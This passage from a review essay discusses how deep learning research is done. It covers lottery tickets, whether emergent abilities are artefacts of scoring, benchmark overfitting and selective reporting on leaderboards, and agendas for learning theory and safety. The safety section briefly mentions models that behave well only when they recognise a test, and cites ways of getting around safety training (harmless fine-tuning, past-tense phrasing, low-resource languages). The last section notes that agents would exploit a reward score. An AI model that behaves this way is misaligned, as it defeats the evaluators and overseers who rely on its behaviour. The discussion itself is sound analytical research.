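The same paper already reported problems. With VGG-19, an image network with 20 million parameters, the procedure found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate of 0.1, and the pruned networks did no better than ones with new random weights. The procedure did find winning tickets at a learning rate of 0.01, or when the rate rose gradually to 0.1 over the first 10,000 steps. For a small residual network, Frankle and Carbin found no settings that worked at 0.1. Moderate pruning also didn't require the original starting weights, since VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its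 weights, start from new random ones, and still match the full network.

In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Carbin and two others reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training rather than to their initial values. With this change, they found subnetworks of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, that matched its accuracy on ImageNet with 20% of the weights. *One ticket to win them all* (2019) independently confirmed that this later starting point matters.

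In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), the same team tried to explain the difference. When they reset a pruned ResNet-50 to its initial weights and retrained it, it reached 73.7% accuracy on ImageNet, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.4% it reached with new random weights. Resetting it instead to its weights from the fifth pass through the data, about 5% of the way into training, closed the gap with the full network.

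They suspected that SGD noise was responsible. To test this, they trained two copies of a network from the same starting point with different random orders of examples, which gave final weights W₁ and W₂. Then they measured the error of the blends αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for α between 0 and 1. They called the starting point stable if the error hardly rose between W₁ and W₂. When copies of the larger networks were trained from initialization, the error of the blends rose to the level of random guessing.

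At the highest levels of pruning tested, subnetworks matched the full network only if they were stable. The small digit-recognition network was stable from the start. Subnetworks of a 20-layer residual network became stable after 500 of 63,000 training steps. Lower learning rates and gradual warmup also made subnetworks stable from the start, which fits the odd dependence on the learning rate. This is still a correlation, and in the two networks tested at many levels of pruning, it held over only part of the range.

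The experiments on small networks were careful and had a good control, so they had internal validity, but the finding lacked external validity. The explanation based on lucky random weights also failed, because a network that has trained for 500 steps no longer has those weights. Frankle and colleagues stopped using the term "winning ticket" for such cases.

The hypothesis is only that a good subnetwork exists, so one unsuccessful search method can't disprove it. Jeffares and van der Schaar think later empirical and theoretical work broadly supports it. But such an existence claim is very hard to test in a large network, where nobody can try all the subnetworks.

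### Jumps made by the scoring rule

Studying a smaller version of a system helps only if it does at least a little of what the large one does. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) suspected that many of these jumps in ability between small and large models came from how researchers scored the answers.

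Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, which improves smoothly as models grow. If a test counts an answer only when all of its L tokens are right, and errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, its accuracy on five-token answers is 3% when p is 0.5, 17% when p is 0.7 and 59% when p is 0.9, which looks like a sudden gain in ability. But the average number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p), falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Small tests exaggerate the jump further. On a test with 20 questions, the model with 3% accuracy would score zero more often than not.

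Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by having four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. More test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image networks that improved smoothly seem to gain an ability suddenly, by counting only the images that the networks reconstructed to within a fixed error.

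This is good evidence that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself. The 92% figure is harder to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two rules, and four models are too few to establish that a curve is smooth. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't rule out genuine emergence.

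Accuracy exaggerates the jump in grokking for a similar reason. An answer counts as right only once its score is higher than all the others. This can't fully explain the jump, though, since the test loss also drops quickly at the end.

### Jumps that remain

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked language models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training, using continuous scores as well as accuracy. Both accuracy and the probability of the right choice began to improve only after the training loss fell below a threshold.

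Random variation between training runs can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared models that differed only in random seed, and found that the results often fell into two groups, with some models succeeding at a task and others failing. The distribution of outcomes shifts gradually as models grow, so someone who trains a single model of each size can see a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on luck. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern with continuous measures.

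In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause of emergent capabilities. They used the public Pythia models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. All the runs at the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, while some of the smaller models never did. Within a run, the probability of the right token jumped between two consecutive saved versions. Inserting the attention weights of 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. These heads included one that attends to the previous token and one that copies, which together make up the induction mechanism.

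The same jumps appeared with synthetic data, where the right attention pattern was known. Each output bit depended on 3 of 16 input bits, and a one-layer transformer learned the output bits one at a time, with long plateaus in between. Nudging its attention towards the right inputs made it learn the task smoothly and almost at once.

The inserted attention weights are much stronger evidence of an internal change than a jump in a score. The jump may be less abrupt than it looks, because the saved versions of the model are mostly 1,000 steps apart and a plot of the probability hides any progress made while it is close to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that scoring rules explain some reported jumps but not all, and that it is an open question which of the others reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

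König and colleagues point out that, by definition, researchers can't study an emergent ability in models too small to have it. Differences between random seeds make this less of an obstacle, because the ability may not always appear at the same size. One small model may have it while another of the same size doesn't, and researchers can then compare the two directly. They could rarely afford to do this with large models.

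## What phenomenon studies and benchmark work each yield

A benchmark is also a simplification, because a fixed test stands in for a broad goal such as recognizing what a photograph shows. Researchers who rely on benchmarks, like those who study minimal settings, therefore have to ask whether their findings hold elsewhere. For image classifiers, the findings held elsewhere better than one would expect from statistics textbooks.

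### Why shared tests worked so well

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces modern benchmarks to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had the authority and money to make shared tasks the norm in AI research. The shift to shared tasks also helped move the field from hand-written rules to machine learning.

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho attributes most of the recent progress in AI to three such habits: researchers share their data, share code that others can run unchanged, and compete on public challenges with an agreed score. Where all three are routine, a researcher can rerun another lab's experiment, or a modified version of it, within minutes of hearing about it. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility".

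Researchers can often check each other's results more easily in benchmark work than in research on phenomena. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, share a dataset, a codebase and a target loss. But to find the fitting error in the Chinchilla paper, researchers first had to reconstruct its data from the colours of dots in a figure.

Donoho also claims, more boldly, that the same habits could have produced many of the striking improvements even if deep learning had never taken off. Challenges had already driven big gains in recognizing faces, fingerprints and speech with older methods. The claim is hard to check because the habits spread while computing power grew enormously and companies invested billions of dollars.

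### A second test set for ImageNet

Statisticians recommend keeping the test set out of model development, because repeatedly adjusting a model to the same test examples eventually fits it to their quirks. Machine learning researchers published their test sets online and tuned models against them for years. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked despite this.

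Benjamin Recht, one of the two critics behind the alchemy speech, helped establish how well they had worked. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave crowd workers the same labelling instructions. Then they tested existing models on it:

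| Model | Accuracy on the old test | Accuracy on the new test | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (older than deep networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, far more than the one point or so that chance could explain. The obvious suspect was overfitting to the old test set. In that case, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because they came out of more rounds of tuning. They generally lost slightly less. Across all the models, the new accuracy was close to

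new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

in percentage points, so a rise from 70% to 80% on the old test corresponded to a rise from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new one. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the models scored almost as well as on the original test. The new photographs were apparently just a little harder.

The ranking therefore carried over, but the scores did not. A claim that a classifier beats humans at 95% may depend on how strictly someone filtered the pictures. But researchers who used ImageNet to choose between two designs usually chose the better one, at least for photographs of this kind. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 surveys of machine learning evaluation and reports little or no overfitting from reused test sets on several other popular benchmarks and in more than 100 public competitions. Most of this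 evidence comes from classification.

### Choosing which scores to publish

Recht and colleagues could run every model themselves, but on newer leaderboards companies have had more control over what the public sees. Chatbot Arena ranks language models using votes from visitors, who enter a prompt and compare two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

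If all 27 versions are equally good and random error in the votes gives each score a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. A rival who submits only one model doesn't get this advantage. In practice the versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them is real, but readers of the leaderboard can't tell how much.

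Access to data was also uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. They also found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Because that test uses the same kind of prompts as the Arena, this result alone doesn't show whether the model became better in general or just learned what Arena visitors like.

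Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the Arena showed their model less often than others. They disclose this. The conflict of interest is a reason to check their estimates, but publishing the best of 27 scores is a problem regardless of who points it out.

### What a score measures

A benchmark may rank models fairly and still not measure what its name suggests. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough because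 reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

One example is a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model could score well and still fail on the same problems with larger numbers.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks' labels match what they measure. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly, and more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Among capability benchmarks, rankings often agreed as well between labels as within them. Among safety benchmarks, rankings often agreed only weakly even within the same label. The accuracy score of BBQ, which is supposed to measure social bias, followed the reasoning benchmarks more closely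 than the other bias benchmarks. This score is the only bias result that companies report for many recent commercial models.

Model size may also explain the finding about capabilities. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to be better at almost everything, so even perfect tests of two separate abilities would produce similar rankings. Comparing models of similar overall strength would be more informative. The BBQ result is harder to dismiss, because BBQ could be compared with other bias benchmarks and matched them less well.

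### Why a score went up

Benchmark papers usually change several things at once. Some changes may help while others hurt, and as Diaz-Rodriguez points out, you can then tell little about any one of them from the final score. The comparison with earlier work can also be unfair. Liao and colleagues collected cases in which an apparent advance disappeared once someone tuned the older method properly. In recommender systems, a simple, older technique, once well tuned, beat all the newer methods it was compared with. On ImageNet, small training tricks together raised the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 by four points, enough to beat some newer, supposedly better designs.

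Scoring software can also make benchmark results harder to compare. In machine translation, different settings of the most common metric changed a system's score by up to 1.8 points, while the two leading systems on one dataset were 0.14 points apart.

A bundle of ten changes that lowers the loss is useful to engineers even if three of the changes do nothing. The bundle becomes a problem when someone wants to carry the improvement over to a different system and doesn't know which changes to take. This happened with batch normalization and Muon, and researchers had to run separate experiments to find out how much each contributed and why.

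### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) blame benchmarking for the dominance of a single approach. They acknowledge the great achievements of large deep learning models but argue that the focus on them has kept AI research from overcoming old problems with explainability, ethical harms and energy use. According to the summary in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they note that support vector machines, Bayesian networks and several other families of methods faded quickly after about 2014. They attribute this partly to benchmarks, which suit methods whose accuracy rises reliably with scale. If only record accuracy leads to prestigious publications, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

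The other methods may simply have been worse. The best argument against this comes from Donoho, who admires benchmarks. He cites work showing that a different architecture, which is easier to explain and needs much less compute, could have matched AlexNet's winning result in the 2012 ImageNet contest. He suggests that if someone had entered it, it might have drawn the attention and investment instead. But nobody knows whether it would have kept improving for another decade as models grew, which is much harder than matching AlexNet in 2012.

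### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues agree that benchmarks organized much of the last decade's progress, but they consider the training of large models "more alchemy than science". They expect a quantitative theory to emerge, which they call learning mechanics, that would predict averages and totals, such as the loss or the sharpness during training. It should start from the equations of training, make predictions that experiments can refute, and include the conditions under which it stops working.

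Four of their five lines of evidence are solvable models, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, and theories of settings like the learning rate. The fifth is that very different networks often end up alike. Convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well on images when they get the same compute, data and training recipe. Two image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Networks trained on text and networks trained on images develop increasingly similar internal representations as they improve. Recent work found, however, that this last result depends heavily on how one measures similarity. If the similarity is real, an explanation can't rest on the details of any one design, which would make a simple theory more likely.

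Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to value understanding over record scores. They think that adding some engineering benefit to a scientific paper to make it seem relevant, as authors often do, usually weakens the science without affecting practice. They would rather researchers set benchmarks aside until an improvement follows naturally from the science.

Simon and colleagues make a stronger case that some theory of deep learning will exist than that it will be useful. As practical results, they cite scaling laws, learning-rate transfer, methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, and optimizers such as Muon. But nobody can yet derive the scaling laws' exponents, engineers can set learning rates without the theory, and Muon became known by winning a speed contest. Their list of problems for the next decade includes why sharpness rises, what makes a good optimizer and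 how to define a feature, questions that a working engineer might have hoped the theory had already answered.

The history is mixed on whether engineers should wait for a theory. LeCun argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory, and Simon and colleagues themselves mention the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says the order is usually the reverse, and that reliable technology grows out of theoretical understanding. Zico Kolter also presented the practitioners' side at the 2024 workshop on scientific methods, in a keynote subtitled "A lukewarm defense of alchemy" (*Is this really science?*).

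The history of flight, which Biderman and colleagues discuss, fits neither order neatly. Early designers adjusted wings by trial and error. The Wright brothers then measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel and compiled tables, well before anyone had a full theory of aerodynamics. Much research on phenomena resembles the Wrights' measurements. Researchers can find by measurement that sharpness levels off at 2 divided by the learning rate, and use that fact, before they know why sharpness rises.

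### Counting prime numbers

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that double descent, grokking and lottery tickets rarely cause problems for people who train real models, so explaining them may be no more useful than solving a puzzle. They think such a phenomenon is worth studying only if studying it improves a broad theory, for instance of how test error depends on model size.

A parody illustrates the danger. It takes an example of double descent and an example of grokking from recent papers, rounds the networks' parameters, and counts how many are prime numbers. In both cases, the count closely follows test performance, though computing it requires no test labels. The parody then offers a mock theory in which hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data make training favour prime weights. An engineer who believed this theory might try to improve a network by penalizing primes.

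The count of prime weights may well follow test performance because it depends on the size of the weights, which often changes during the same stretch of training. An intervention would quickly show that the theory is wrong. If weights are rounded to whole numbers, moving one from 3.4 to 3.6 changes it from 3, a prime, to 4, but barely affects what the network does. The parody is a fair criticism of the many published explanations that rest on a curve that rises and falls with test accuracy. It applies less to the best work on grokking, which relied on ablations and on predictions made in advance.

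Jeffares and van der Schaar also point out that every network already has a perfect explanation, because anyone with the weights and the data can calculate each activation and update exactly. This explanation predicts everything the network does but is almost useless, so people must want more from an explanation than accuracy.

They don't want researchers to abandon these phenomena. Work on grokking led to a more numerically stable softmax, and double descent made people reconsider what they believed about overfitting. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, said in 2023 that he no longer thought people should work on lottery tickets as a research area, though he still saw lessons in the original paper for how to do science.

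Jeffares and van der Schaar's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It covers only edge cases, which they define as phenomena that aren't prominent in practice, so their conclusion that these have little direct practical relevance follows partly from the definition. By contrast, scaling laws, the edge of stability and induction heads all occur in language models. It is also hard to predict what will be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that a noisy guess is still better than a random one, which is true, but the guess can be very noisy. For example, the infinitely wide networks of lazy training described real networks poorly, but studying such limits still led to a practical rule for setting learning rates.

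### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues suggest judging progress by whether researchers can use their knowledge to predict a property of a model before training finishes, intervene when training goes wrong, or design a training procedure that produces the property they want. Each ability is meant to be harder than the one before.

Predicting a model's loss is now routine, but predicting what it will memorize is not. Companies would like to know which training passages a large model will be able to repeat word for word, since some may be private. Researchers tried to forecast this from smaller models and from partly trained ones, but neither worked well enough. They did better with a more modest prediction, that models are more likely to memorize text they see late in training. The first experiments found that order had no effect, but later ones with better methods confirmed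 the prediction.

Examples of intervention are rarer. In one, researchers noticed that a language model suddenly developed internal structure reflecting syntax and later improved at grammar. By changing when the structure appeared, they confirmed that it helped cause the improvement.

Design is hardest. A developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession in the same proportion as in official employment statistics. Matching those proportions in the training pictures isn't enough, and no known training method reliably works, so developers tend to adjust the finished product instead. When DALL-E 2 produced mostly images of white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts.

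This is a better standard than surprise or elegance, but it doesn't separate understanding from skilful search. The inventors of batch normalization designed a faster training procedure, but their explanation of why it worked later failed its tests. Biderman and colleagues accept that someone could fit a curve or search through enough settings without understanding anything. They treat the three abilities as necessary signs of a good theory and don't claim they are sufficient.

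### Money, careers and access

A researcher's choice between these kinds of work also depends on what conferences accept. Diaz-Rodriguez describes a "complexity premium" in which reviewers treat large models and intricate theory as signs of depth. A large lab can produce both, while a small group with a simple idea may struggle to publish it. Simon and colleagues also warn that reviewers undervalue simplicity. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite a study of the values expressed in machine learning papers, in which 96% of papers appealed to performance.

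Studies in minimal settings are much more accessible than benchmark work because most of the experiments run on modest hardware and a standard textbook covers most of the background. A new method that fails to beat the old one is hard to publish, but researchers who ask an open question can publish whatever answer they get, so they should be less tempted to force a positive result.

This research also gets attention. Jeffares and van der Schaar counted 389 papers at three major conferences in 2024 that mention double descent, grokking or lottery tickets. Some of these papers may only mention the phenomena without studying them, but Nakkiran and Belkin's 2022 complaint that such work had no established venue seems less urgent now.

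After a cheap experiment, someone still has to check the finding in a large model, which is expensive. Small groups therefore depend on companies to run the decisive tests, or at least to release models along with saved versions from training. For example, several groups have used the public Pythia models to study memorization, induction heads and sudden gains in ability without training anything that large themselves.

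### What safety researchers hope for

A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test can still pass a safety benchmark. Some safety researchers therefore want to know what a model has learned and how training produced it. Marius Hobbhahn's *Science of Deep Learning* (2022) sets out an agenda for this. He proposes to pick a phenomenon, such as grokking or the ability to add two-digit numbers, find out when it occurs, look inside the network, form a falsifiable hypothesis, and test it in several ways. Under this agenda, one person with automated tools should eventually be able to understand an important component of a network in less than a day.

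Hobbhahn also suggests ways to test whether understanding has really increased:

- Before training, predict from the size, data, compute and other settings whether a network will learn a given property.
- Predict from its circuits whether a trained network can do two-digit addition, before giving it any sums.
- Find the part of a network responsible for a task using only ten prompts.
- Find the "car circuit" in a language model within an hour.

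These are benchmarks, although they measure the researcher instead of the model. They would be hard to pass with a theory about prime numbers.

Current safety methods leave plenty of room for improvement. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which people weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmless data, or got around it by phrasing a request in the past tense or in a language with little training text. Simon and colleagues add that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. But learning mechanics would be of limited use for inspecting a particular model. Its proponents say it is too low-level to explain what the model's internal parts mean. They compare it to physics, the study of circuits to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology.

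One commenter on Hobbhahn's agenda considered it among the least useful areas for people who care about safety. The commenter said that academics had spent years studying why deep learning works without settling the question, that many people outside safety also wanted the answer, and that any insight into training might make models more capable. Another reader strongly disagreed, arguing that many easy discoveries remain because training works so well in practice that few people bother to understand it.

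Hobbhahn concedes that this research could advance capabilities and suggests keeping some results private, but he expects understanding to help safety more than capabilities. The record so far gives some reason to doubt this, since companies have used scaling laws, probably the most influential result in this area, mainly to train stronger models more efficiently. Research on circuits and features is more directly connected to safety because it aims to find out what a trained model is doing.

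### When agents do the searching

AI agents make it much easier to improve a score without explaining the improvement, as two of them did in the optimizer contest described earlier. If such searches become routine, engineers will have less need for a theory to help them decide what to try.

Biderman and colleagues object that this confuses optimization with understanding. A research process that nobody can follow produces better models whose failures are as mysterious as before. Simon and colleagues consider the more ambitious possibility that AI will work out the theory itself. They answer that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems. The second claim is a forecast about how good AI will become at research, and it could easily turn out wrong.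 The third would hold even then, because an explanation that only machines can follow doesn't help a human overseer.

Automated search also makes the best-of-27 problem much worse. An agent that tries 10,000 equally good variants once each will find one that scores almost four standard deviations above average by chance. Rerunning the winner with new random seeds corrects for this and takes little compute compared with the search. Testing whether the variant also helps at a larger scale takes more, and the agent's original score doesn't predict the result.

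Minimal settings also suit agents because the experiments are short and need little compute. An agent could run the same small network under a thousand conditions to map where grokking occurs, which is tedious for a person. Deciding what to reward is harder. Researchers could ask an agent to predict the results of training runs that haven't happened yet, including runs in which someone removes the supposed cause. This would give explanations a shared, public score like the one that worked so well for image classifiers. Agents would also learn to exploit the score's weaknesses, for instance by fitting a flexible curve that predicts every test run without explaining the results, so the runs would have to keep changing.
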